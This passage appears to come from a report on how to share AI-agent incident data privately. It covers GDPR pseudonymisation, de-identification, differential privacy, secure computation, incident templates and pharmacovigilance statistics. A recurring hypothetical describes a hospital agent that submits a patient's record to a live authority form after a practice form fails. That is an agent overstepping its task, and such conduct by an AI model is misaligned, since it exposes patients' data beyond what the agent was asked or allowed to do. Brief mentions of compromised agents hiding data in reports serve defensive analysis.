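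Private facts are especially hard to remove from an agent's reasoning text because the agent restates them in new words. For example, a search for a patient's name won't find "the dialysis patient born in Kraków".

Logs can also contain access tokens, which work like passwords. Investigators want to know which token the agent used, because that shows whose permissions the agent had, but they don't need the token itself. G should delete the token from the log, and also cancel it in case an earlier copy of the log has already been shared outside G. The log probably also contains D's instructions to the agent. These may be trade secrets, so D should check the log before G sends it to C.

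Pustozerova and colleagues also describe two deliberate threats. A compromised agent could hide confidential data inside a report that looks harmless, and an attacker could cause an incident to make the victim disclose secrets in its report. Both are reasons to keep detailed logs but disclose little of what they contain.

Even a short record of a rare event can reveal who was involved. If a local newspaper has covered the stray submission, "a German hospital whose agent sent a patient's record to a live government site" identifies G without naming it. Pustozerova and colleagues would replace narrative text with standard categories broad enough for many reports to share, because a rare combination of categories can also be identifying. The GDPR protects people, not organisations, so the reasons to keep G's name secret are mostly trust and contract. If the hospital is small, though, its name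 may help someone identify the patient.

### Personal for one party, anonymous for another

The GDPR applies to personal data, information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Data are pseudonymous if codes have replaced the names but someone with additional information can still match the codes to the names. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. A coded record is difficult to classify when the recipient cannot get the key.

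The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

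The press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), describes three rulings:

- A personal opinion always relates to the person who expressed it. A nurse's remark about the agent is therefore data about the nurse.
- Pseudonymous data are not personal for everyone in every case. If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
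- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original holder could identify when it collected the data. The SRB therefore owed people this information whatever Deloitte could work out.

The judgment interpreted the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines the key terms identically. In practice, G should mention safety exchanges in its privacy notice before it has an incident to share.

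The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has turned the ruling into a detailed test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it has to be insignificant in reality. A dataset is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria:

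- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a person that general knowledge wouldn't reveal.

A dataset that fails one of these tests may still be anonymous, but the sender must investigate further. The sender should also consider what the recipient could pay someone else to do. The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, and it expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper.

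Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) applies the test to clinical trials, where a hospital sends coded patient data to researchers and keeps the key. The data may be anonymous for the researchers but remain personal for the hospital.

In the exchange between D, G and C, D holds the original log on G's behalf, so a coded record of the incident is personal data for D. C has no log and may be unable to identify anyone. But under the draft, data also become personal for C if C is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the patient, and C will want to discuss the record with D. A promise not to re-identify anyone doesn't solve this, because the EDPB accepts contract terms only as a supplement to technical measures.

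The best solution is to describe the software and leave out the patient. For example, the finding "This version of the agent may submit to a live form when the practice form fails" does not relate to any patient, even for a reader who has the whole log.

### Possible changes to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data to take account of the recipient's point of view. The member states rejected this. In October 2026 their Council agreed to keep the current definition and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymous data are personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

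The privacy group noyb thinks the change would narrow the definition anyway. It says user IDs, IP addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Lewis Silkin's account and noyb's objection may be compatible, since a new article can change how a definition works without changing its words. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position in October, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing definition applies until the institutions adopt a text.

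### Permission to share, and to send abroad

The GDPR applies even if G plans to anonymise the record before sharing it, because anonymising is itself a use of personal data. The EDPB says anonymising needs a legal basis under Article 6 and, for health data, an exemption under Article 9(2). The EDPB presumes that G's existing legal basis covers anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. But G collected the record to care for a patient, and warning a hospital in California is arguably a different purpose.

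A private company can often rely on its "legitimate interests" to share ordinary personal data, such as an engineer's name, but that basis alone isn't enough for health data. G might use the exemptions for managing health services or ensuring the quality and safety of care. These generally depend on a supporting provision in EU or German law, which G's data protection officer should identify. Because only one patient is involved, G could also ask for that patient's explicit consent. German criminal law separately punishes medical staff who reveal patients' secrets without authority.

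Sending personal data outside the EU requires a further legal ground. One such ground is a Commission decision that the receiving country protects data adequately. The decision for the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so senders should check that it still stands. Many non-profit hospitals can't join because the framework is open only to organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation. If C is one of them, G can use the Commission's standard contractual clauses after assessing whether US law would undermine them.

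It is less clear whether G needs any of this when C can't identify the patient. *EDPS v SRB* concerned the duty to inform people, not transfers abroad. But under the EDPB's draft, the sender would have to treat the data as personal and meet all its GDPR obligations, so G should assume the transfer rules apply. The NSA centre that takes voluntary reports is a harder case than C, because the EDPB lists foreign intelligence agencies among those who may be able to identify people when others can't, so a record that is anonymous for a hospital may not be anonymous for such an agency.

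### The American method for health data

HIPAA gives US hospitals two ways to de-identify health data. Under the simpler one, Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email and IP addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and any date relating to the patient that is more precise than a year. The hospital must remove places smaller than a state, though it may usually keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

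The alternative is for a qualified expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the data, and to document the reasons. This costs more, but it can keep details that the list would remove, such as the month of a patient's treatment.

Safe Harbor is easy to apply and check, but it can leave a rare diagnosis next to a state and a year, which may be enough to identify someone. It also doesn't require hospitals to remove the names of their own staff, which are personal data in the EU. C could therefore comply with Safe Harbor and still send G a file covered by the GDPR.

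### k-anonymity

In the 1990s Massachusetts released state employees' hospital records with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought a voter list for $20, compared it with the records by postcode, birth date and sex, and found that only one record matched the state's governor.

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati responded with k-anonymity. The editor chooses the details that an outsider might already know, such as region, hospital size and month, and makes them less specific until at least k records share every combination that appears. With k = 5, a reader who knows all of these details about G cannot narrow it down to fewer than five reports.

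k-anonymity doesn't hide what the reports in a group have in common. If all five reports in G's group describe a leak of patient data, the reader learns that G leaked patient data without knowing which report is G's. Two tables that are each safe alone can identify a hospital when combined, because only one hospital may fit both. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of attackers who file crafted reports themselves. With k = 5, an attacker could submit four false reports that match G's known details, and the only other report in the group would be G's.

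An unprecedented incident is easier to identify from its report because there are no similar reports to confuse it with. The editor would have to leave the report out or generalise it until it contained little more than "an AI system failed at a hospital".

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects private data by adding random noise to published statistics. A method is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.5 that factor is about 1.65, so a published result reveals little about whether any particular incident is in the data.

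The noise added to counts usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and is symmetric. Its scale is the most that one incident can change the count, divided by ε. If one incident can change the count by at most 1 and ε is 0.5, the scale is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is the scale times √2, or about 2.8.

| | True count of 40 | True count of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation as a share of the count | 7% | 94% |
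| Range that contains 95% of published values | 34 to 46 | −3 to 9 |
| Chance that the published value is zero or less | Practically none | 11% |
| Chance that it is at least double the true count | Practically none | 11% |

An intermediary could publish the figure of 40 and readers would still see the trend. The figure of 3 would be useless, and readers could easily mistake the noise in it for a sudden rise or a complete recovery.

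The calculation protects one incident, but participants may want to hide whether their organisation reported any. If a hospital can contribute up to ten incidents, removing that hospital can change the count by 10. The noise scale then rises to 20 and the standard deviation to about 28, which is too large for the count of 40 to be useful either. An intermediary that wants to protect whole hospitals would have to limit how many incidents it counts from each one, or collect far more reports.

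Repeating a release weakens the protection. If the intermediary publishes the same count 12 times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8. The values of ε add up to 6, and the factor of 1.65 becomes about 400. The intermediary therefore needs to set a total for ε in advance and stop publishing once it reaches that total.

### Joint totals that nobody sees in parts

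Secure computation lets several organisations calculate a total without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose three hospitals have had 4, 7 and 2 incidents. The first picks three numbers that add up to 4, such as 51, −60 and 13. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 13, the total number of incidents, but no hospital has seen another's count. Real systems choose the numbers so that a single one reveals nothing about the count it came from.

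A team at MIT built a more elaborate system, SCRAM, to measure losses from cyberattacks. Leo de Castro, Andrew Lo and colleagues described it in *SCRAM: A Platform for Securely Measuring Cyber Risk* (2020). Each company encrypts its answers on its own computer. A central server calculates with the encrypted answers without being able to read them, and the companies have to cooperate to decrypt the result.

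In the pilot, six large companies compared how widely they had adopted 171 security measures, and linked the financial losses from 49 incidents to the measures that had failed. The largest losses involved failures to stop malware, traffic through unauthorised network ports, and poor log management. Companies rarely disclose such losses to competitors, so it is impressive that the pilot obtained this data. But six volunteers with 49 incidents can't represent an industry, and the encryption can't verify that companies entered honest figures.

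Insurers may be the best candidates to try a system like SCRAM for AI incidents. It could let them pool data on their losses without showing one another their claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a shared incident database for the insurance industry that combines public information with data from policyholders.

Secure computation hides each participant's input, but the result can still reveal it. With only two participants, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. In an EDPB example of the same problem with published totals, six engineers together earn €550,000 and the five in one team earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. Organisations can add noise to a joint total, but the total must be large enough to remain useful with the noise added. Participants also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident, because nobody can inspect the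 individual entries afterwards.

### Bringing the analyst to the data

In a controlled environment, the data stay with their holder or a trusted host, and approved analysts work on them there. The analysts can't copy anything out, and staff check the results before release. OpenSAFELY is a strict version that lets researchers in England study the health records of most of the population. Researchers write their programs with made-up data, the platform runs them on the real records, and the researchers see only the checked results.

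A program is unlikely to explain a single strange incident, so an investigator would probably have to read the log. The investigator can follow the agent step by step, which statistics don't allow. The drawbacks are that someone outside the hospital sees private data, the host needs trained staff, and the work is slow. G also needs a legal basis for the access. If an engineer at D reads the log from California, EU regulators generally treat that as a transfer abroad, even though the file never leaves Germany.

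| Form of release | What it hides | Where it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-anonymous table | Which report in a group belongs to whom | Rare events, and groups that share the same secret | Patterns among many similar incidents |
| Differentially private statistics | Whether any one incident is in the data | Small counts and repeated releases | Public trends |
| Secure computation | Each participant's own figures | Few participants, false entries, questions about causes | Losses and rates that rivals won't disclose |
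| Controlled environment | The raw log, from everyone except approved analysts | Large numbers of users, urgent warnings | The cause of one severe incident |
| Short written record | Everything the sender leaves out | Readers who already know about the event | A warning that others can act on today |

To show trends, an intermediary should publish statistics with added noise if the counts are large enough, and otherwise combine categories or wait for more reports. For a single severe incident, noise would obscure what happened, so the sender should issue a short written record at once and let a few investigators examine the log under supervision.

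### Does cleaning remove the lesson?

Engineers may object that the private details are the ones they need. Perhaps the agent left the practice environment because of an odd phrase in the nurse's instruction, or a blank field in the patient's record. If G removes both, C receives an account that omits the cause. This objection is serious, and better redaction software won't resolve it, because nobody knows which details matter until someone has investigated.

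The reply is to investigate first and clean the result, with different access for different readers. NASA's analysts work this way with pilots' reports, since they can call the reporter before they remove the name. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly suggest that the level of detail should depend on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident, or for a court. For the incident at G, there could be four levels:

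- The public and other developers read the finding, which describes only the agent's behaviour.
- D's other customers read a cleaned account of the event.
- Two or three named investigators read the full log in a controlled environment.
- Authorities and courts get what the law entitles them to see.

Under tiered access, most readers have to trust the investigators' explanation. D can reduce this problem by reproducing the failure with a fictional patient. It would run the same version of the agent with the same tools and instructions, a broken practice form, and a copy of the health authority's site on an isolated network. If the agent fails again, D can share the new log without exposing a patient, after removing access tokens and its own trade secrets. If the agent doesn't fail, the trigger may be in the real record, or the agent may behave differently from one run to the next. D would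 need many runs to tell which.

### The cleaned record of the incident at G

The table shows what G could do with the original log.

| In the log | In the cleaned record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's name, birth date, insurance number and diagnosis | "One patient's record" | The failure can be understood without them |
| The name of the nurse who set the task | Removed | It is personal data and would invite blame |
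| The nurse's comment that "the practice page is down again" | "The practice form had failed before" | The comment relates to the nurse, but the fact may help others |
| A family doctor's letter that the agent opened | Removed | The doctor and the relatives it mentions had no part in the incident |
| The hospital's name and town | "A hospital in the EU" | The region tells readers which laws may have affected the task |
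| The exact time of the submission | "Second half of 2026" | Someone could match the time to the health authority's own log |
| The health authority's web address | "A public authority's live form" | The address would reveal the region |
| An access token for the patient record system | Removed, and cancelled | A reader could use it |
| D's full instructions to the agent | "The agent could reach the open web" | The wording may be a trade secret, but this condition explains the failure |
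| The agent's version, its tools and the order of its actions | Kept | Other hospitals need them to check their own systems |

The cleaned account for D's customers could read:

> In the second half of 2026, a hospital in the EU instructed an administrative agent to fill in a practice form. The form did not load, and it had failed before. The agent, which could reach the open web, found a public authority's live form and submitted one patient's record there. No filter limited the addresses it could submit to. A network filter at another hospital blocked the same attempt.

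D would add the version number and the list of tools. G should then give the account to a colleague who knows nothing about the incident and ask them to find the hospital. If a newspaper has already reported the story, the colleague will probably find it within minutes, and G should delete the region and the reference to a public authority.

D can still connect the account to the patient through the original log, so G should treat the account as personal data and send it only to recipients with whom G has a legal basis to share it. Other recipients need only a one-sentence warning that this version of the agent may submit real data to a live form when a practice form fails to load and the agent can reach the open web.

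## Writing reports that can be combined, and analysing them

Other hospitals can act on the cleaned account of the incident at G. But an intermediary that receives hundreds of such accounts can't count or compare them unless everyone answers the same questions. The table shows a record with fixed fields, filled in for both events in the hypothetical case. Both hospitals are assumed to have used version 4.2 of D's agent.

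| Field | The incident at G | The near miss at C |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent submitted one patient's record to a public authority's live form | The agent tried to submit a record to a live form, and a filter blocked it |
| System and version | D's administrative agent 4.2, with a web browser | The same |
| Task and permissions | Fill in a practice form; could read patient records and reach the open web | The same task; web access only through a filter |
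| Conditions | The practice form failed to load | The same |
| Harm or near miss | Incident: disclosure of one record | Near miss: nothing left the hospital |
| Suspected cause | The agent looks for a working form when the practice form fails | The same |
| Strength of evidence | One event with a full log; nobody has reproduced it | One event with a filter log only |
| Fix tried | A list of approved addresses | None; the filter was already there |
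| Result | No test yet | The filter blocked the one known attempt |
| Prohibition adopted | No named patient data to any authority (G's own policy, binds only G) | None |
| Scope statement | Version 4.2 on form-filling tasks with open web access, second half of 2026; other versions unknown | Version 4.2 on the same task behind this filter, second half of 2026 |

The scope statement lists the systems, places, uses and dates for which someone claims that a finding, fix or prohibition holds. How to tell whether an agent incident generalises is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Until someone has an answer, reporters should limit their claims to the versions and tasks they have examined, and mark anything wider as a guess.

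Reports about agents also need more detail than reports about older software. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend reporting the whole sequence of steps that led to the failure, along with how much autonomy the agent had and how much it used. At G, the agent could reach the entire web for a task that needed one page. An analyst who finds the same gap between access and need in twenty records can see a pattern that no single hospital could. The order of the steps can be hard to establish because the agent and its tools may run on machines whose clocks show different times, so the reporter should note which clock each time came from.

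### Why observation, cause, fix and prohibition need separate fields

Suppose G wrote in a single box, "The agent ignored its instructions, so we banned it from sending patient data." A reader couldn't tell whether someone had seen the agent ignore an instruction or had only inferred it. D might later find that the instruction never mentioned live websites. The reported cause would then be wrong, but the submission would still have happened. If the event and its cause are in separate fields, D can correct the cause without changing anyone's count of stray submissions.

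Reports need one field for the fix and another for its result, so that analysts can work out how often a fix fails. If hospitals report only the fixes they kept, every fix in the pooled data will look successful.

A prohibition needs its own field so that analysts don't count it as evidence. If ten hospitals record G's rule, they may all have copied it from the same law firm's template, so the ten records may reflect only one lawyer's opinion. The field should name who issued the rule and whom it binds.

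### What the existing templates ask for

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the most widely discussed template, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The paper collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory.

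| Status in the OECD framework | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; information about the submitter; supporting material; severity; type of harm |
| Optional, but important for pooling | Name and version of the system; date; country; breadth of deployment; level of autonomy; actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident |
| No criterion of its own | Permissions; strength of evidence; result of a fix; scope; who issued a prohibition |

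The short mandatory list makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, because a patient can describe what an agent did to them but can't know its version number. But a report without the version is nearly useless to engineers, who can't tell whether the failure concerns the software they run. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting forms to make more criteria mandatory, and an exchange among hospitals and developers should require the version, the permissions and the conditions.

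The "actions taken" criterion covers prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. D's address list and G's ban could both be recorded under it, although only the list is a fix. An exchange can split this criterion and still convert its records to the OECD format. Keeping the records convertible would be worthwhile because McGregor reports that the framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at its international counterpart, ISO.

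The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used a version with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, so an analyst who counted reports would have overstated the number of incidents nearly fivefold. The database also records "variants", which are later events with causes, harms and systems similar to those of a known incident, and "issues", which are alleged harms that nobody has yet observed. The blocked attempt at C would fit well as a variant of the incident at G.

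The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed what compulsory reports should contain. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. It recommends that the same content inform voluntary reports and reports from the public. This list is closer to what an investigator needs than the OECD's seven mandatory items, because it requires technical data and context.

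### Where the definitions still clash

Two databases can use the same fields but have different criteria for what counts as an incident. The OECD requires an incident to have led to harm, which includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database counts both harm and near harm as incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), an earlier CSET paper, requires tangible or intangible harm that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system.

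| Definition | The submission at G | The blocked attempt at C | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard | 1 |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident | 2 |
| Dixon and Frase (2024) | Incident | Not an incident | 1 |
| US federal practices | Control incident | Control near miss | 1 |

Dixon and Frase also compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and found it hard to draw parallels because the two use conflicting definitions of harm and risk. AIAAIC's categories, for example, include damage to the reputation or finances of the company that ran the system.

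Safety and security specialists also classify events differently. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security work protects an AI system from attackers, while safety work protects outsiders from the AI system. A security form therefore has many questions about the attacker, but there was no attacker at G. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because data on them are politically easier to collect, and explicitly label the data as security data so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all AI harm. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as vulnerability, hazard, safety incident and security incident.

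Even the definition of "deployer" varies between sources. In one incident, the AI Incident Database lists as deployers both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the EU AI Act, under which a person who uses a system privately is not a deployer.

An intermediary can avoid most of these disputes by recording the facts that the definitions depend on: whether anyone suffered harm, whether the data left the organisation, and whether someone instructed the agent to do what it did or tricked it into doing so. An analyst with those facts can later apply any of the definitions, including one that a legislature has not yet written.

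### How medicine pools reports across countries

Doctors have had to solve the same problem for suspected drug side effects. A reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 may never appear in a clinical trial, and a small country may see it only once. Since 1968, countries have therefore sent their reports to VigiBase, a World Health Organization (WHO) database maintained by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025 (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*). More than 180 members of the WHO's monitoring programme contribute. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The global medicines safety database*, the pooled data help them find problems that their national data alone might not show.

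Each report follows an international standard called E2B, which has fields for the patient, the reactions and the drugs, plus free text. The reporter marks each drug as suspected, interacting or concomitant (merely taken at the same time). A doctor can therefore report a suspicion without claiming to know the cause. A form for AI incidents could use the same labels for the model, its tools and the websites it visited.

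Reporters also use shared vocabularies, WHODrug for medicines and MedDRA for reactions. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* describes MedDRA's five levels, which run from very specific terms up to "system organ classes". A patient's report of feeling queasy, for example, is coded as "nausea", which belongs to a group of digestive symptoms and finally to gastrointestinal disorders. Analysts can search for a specific term, or combine related terms when a narrow search finds too few cases.

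AI has no shared vocabulary as widely used, but Allmendinger and colleagues show how one can be used to analyse incidents from several databases together. They merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents and sorted them into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Two language models did most of the sorting. The main model's labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents. The two models' labels matched less consistently on who had deployed a system than on the type of risk, so people filling in reports still have to use some judgement, even with a shared vocabulary.

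### Finding duplicates

The same patient can appear in a drug database several times. A doctor and a manufacturer may both report the case, someone may fail to link a follow-up to the first report, or several companies may find the same case in a medical journal. The EU's medicines agency, EMA, holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases. Panajotovikj and Mestres found about 11.1 million reports in both VigiBase and the main US drug database, so adding the two totals would count those reports twice.

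The Uppsala centre searches VigiBase for duplicates with a program called vigiMatch. It compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and a broad class of reaction, then adds up points for and against a match. A shared rare drug adds more points than shared paracetamol, because it is less likely to be a coincidence. A mismatch in the reactions subtracts fewer points than a mismatch in the drugs, because people describe reactions less consistently.

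Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, improved the program by extracting dates from the free text and accounting for how common a drug is in each country. For vaccines, 92% of the pairs the new version flagged were real duplicates, and it found 80–85% of the known ones. For other medicines, only 54% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates, and it found 40–86% of the known ones, depending on the test set, compared with 24–53% for the older method.

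Figures published before the improvement probably understate the number of duplicates. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, set aside 667,322 suspected duplicates, or 2% of the 33.2 million VigiBase reports in December 2022. The older method probably missed many more.

Vaccination reports can also produce false matches. When a health service vaccinates thousands of people of similar age in the same week, reports about different people look alike. AI agents will create this problem constantly, because thousands of customers may run identical software on the same task.

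### Searching for pairs that appear too often

Once analysts have removed the duplicates, they look for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than chance would explain. Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 300 name a certain drug and 10,000 mention a rash. If the two had nothing to do with each other, about 300 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 3 reports would mention both. Suppose the database has 12. The Uppsala centre's measure of the difference is the information component (IC), whose formula appears in *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors*, a study of drugs that reduce stomach acid:

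IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

With 12 reports observed and 3 expected, the IC is log₂(12.5 / 3.5), or about 1.8. An IC of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means it appears twice as often. Adding 0.5 to both numbers keeps very small numbers from producing alarming results. With 1 report observed and 0.1 expected, the plain ratio is 10, but the adjusted ratio is only 2.5.

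Analysts also calculate a lower limit for the IC to allow for chance. The approximation in *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* gives a lower limit of about 0.86 for 12 observed reports and 3 expected. The Uppsala centre treats any lower limit above zero as a signal, according to *A Disproportionality Analysis for Association of Systemic Capillary Leak Syndrome*. The single report with 0.1 expected has a lower limit of about −2.5, so it wouldn't count as a signal.

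A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug causes the reaction. *Evaluation of the safety profile of rotavirus vaccines* makes this point about voluntary reports in general. Patients who take a heart drug already have heart problems, so reports about that drug will mention heart attacks whether or not it causes them. News coverage can prompt doctors to report one reaction and ignore others. Undetected duplicates can also create a signal. If the 12 reports described only 4 patients and the expected number stayed at 3, the IC would fall to about 0.4 and its lower limit would be well below zero.

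An intermediary could run the same calculation on pairs of agents and failures. If D's agent had an IC of 1.8 for stray submissions, the defect might be real. The IC might also be high because D's agent fills in forms all day, while an agent that only summarises documents has no chance to submit anything. D's warning would also have led its customers to search their logs for this failure, which could raise the number of reports.

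The measure can also miss serious problems because it compares each agent with all the others. If every agent on the market submitted data to live forms, the expected number would rise for all of them and no agent would stand out. But AI investigators can run the same agent hundreds of times under the same conditions, with and without the suspected cause, which doctors can't do with a patient.

### Rates need a denominator

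Suppose one hospital reports 3 stray submissions in 10,000 runs of its agent, and another reports 6 in 60,000. The first hospital's rate is three times as high, at 3 per 10,000 runs compared with 1, but the second would look worse if both reported only the number of incidents.

With so few events, chance could still explain the difference. If both hospitals had the same true rate, the smaller one would have 3 or more of the 9 incidents about one time in eight. An analyst should report the rates with their uncertainty, and wait for more data before telling the first hospital it is doing something wrong.

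It may also be better to count only the runs in which the failure could have occurred. This failure seems to require a broken practice form, so a hospital whose forms never break could run the agent a million times and learn nothing about it. If the practice form failed in only 20 of the first hospital's 10,000 runs, the useful figure is 3 stray submissions in 20 opportunities, or 15%. The OECD's optional question about breadth of deployment, with answers such as "pilot project" or "widespread deployment", is too coarse for either calculation. Participants in an exchange should report the number of runs every month and, where possible, the number in which the suspected conditions occurred.

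### When G and D report the same event

G reports the stray submission because its patient was affected, and D reports it because its agent failed. C reports the blocked attempt. The intermediary now has three records of two events, and a careless analyst would count three agent failures.

Reports of the same event can look quite different. Russo and colleagues give the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. Editors of the AI Incident Database have linked reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues built a program that suggests the most likely matches. The program did much better when it compared full descriptions as well as titles.

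De-identification makes it harder to match records of the same event, because it removes exact dates and places. It can also lead the intermediary to merge records of different events. Without the hospital names, the records from G and C look so similar that someone might merge them, which would destroy the evidence that the failure has happened more than once.

The E2B standard offers a simple solution by including a field for the numbers a case received in earlier reports. G can give its incident a random number and share that number with D, so that both can include it in their reports. The intermediary can then match the two records without learning which hospital G is. This works only if reporters know about one another. If a journalist or the health authority files a report too, someone still has to compare the descriptions.

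### What a lack of incidents can mean

Suppose D retrains its agent, runs the new version 1,000 times with a broken practice form, and sees no stray submissions. D can't conclude that the failure is gone. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives this limit approximately. At that rate, a customer with 60,000 such runs could see about 180 stray submissions.

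The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If D tested ten situations 100 times each, the repetitions may add little information. In the worst case, D has only ten independent tests, and the limit rises to about 26%.

A lack of reports from a participant in an exchange is harder to interpret than silence in a test. There may have been no incidents, nobody may have noticed them, or somebody may have noticed and kept quiet. OpenAI apparently took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, and a monthly report during that time would have shown no incidents. An exchange should ask members to report zeros explicitly, and to say how many runs they had and how they searched for incidents. Unlike a missing report, "No incidents in 8,000 runs, after an automated search of all outgoing requests" is useful evidence.

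### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can show roughly how much is missing from both. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose hospital staff report 40 incidents in a year, a separate search of network logs finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The log search found 12 of the 40 incidents that staff reported, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, its 30 incidents are 30% of the total, so there were about 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither.

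The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which means that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. The error can go in either direction:

- If the same incidents are easy to find both ways, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. With 20 incidents in common, the formula gives 60.
- If the lists tend to cover different incidents, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. With 6 in common, the formula gives 200. This could happen if staff don't bother to report anything that the network filter has already recorded.

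Missed duplicates also shrink the overlap and raise the estimate, so an intermediary has to match its records before making the estimate. Both lists must use the same definition of an incident and cover the same period. Even if all these conditions hold, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 in this example.

The estimate would almost certainly be too low for public AI databases. They rely largely on the news, so they tend to record the same widely reported incidents and miss the same obscure ones. The estimate also leaves out incidents that neither method could ever detect.

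### How many incidents reach company filings

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (October 2026) show that little of the public record of AI incidents reaches companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the SEC. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They excluded the rest, mostly because the company was private or because they couldn't identify a company with enough confidence. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the 12 months after the incident, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

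| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a specific account of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 7 of the 307 incidents (2.3%) led to a disclosure that an investor could trace to the event. Those incidents mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help it buy and sell homes. The general language was often only loosely relevant, and matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

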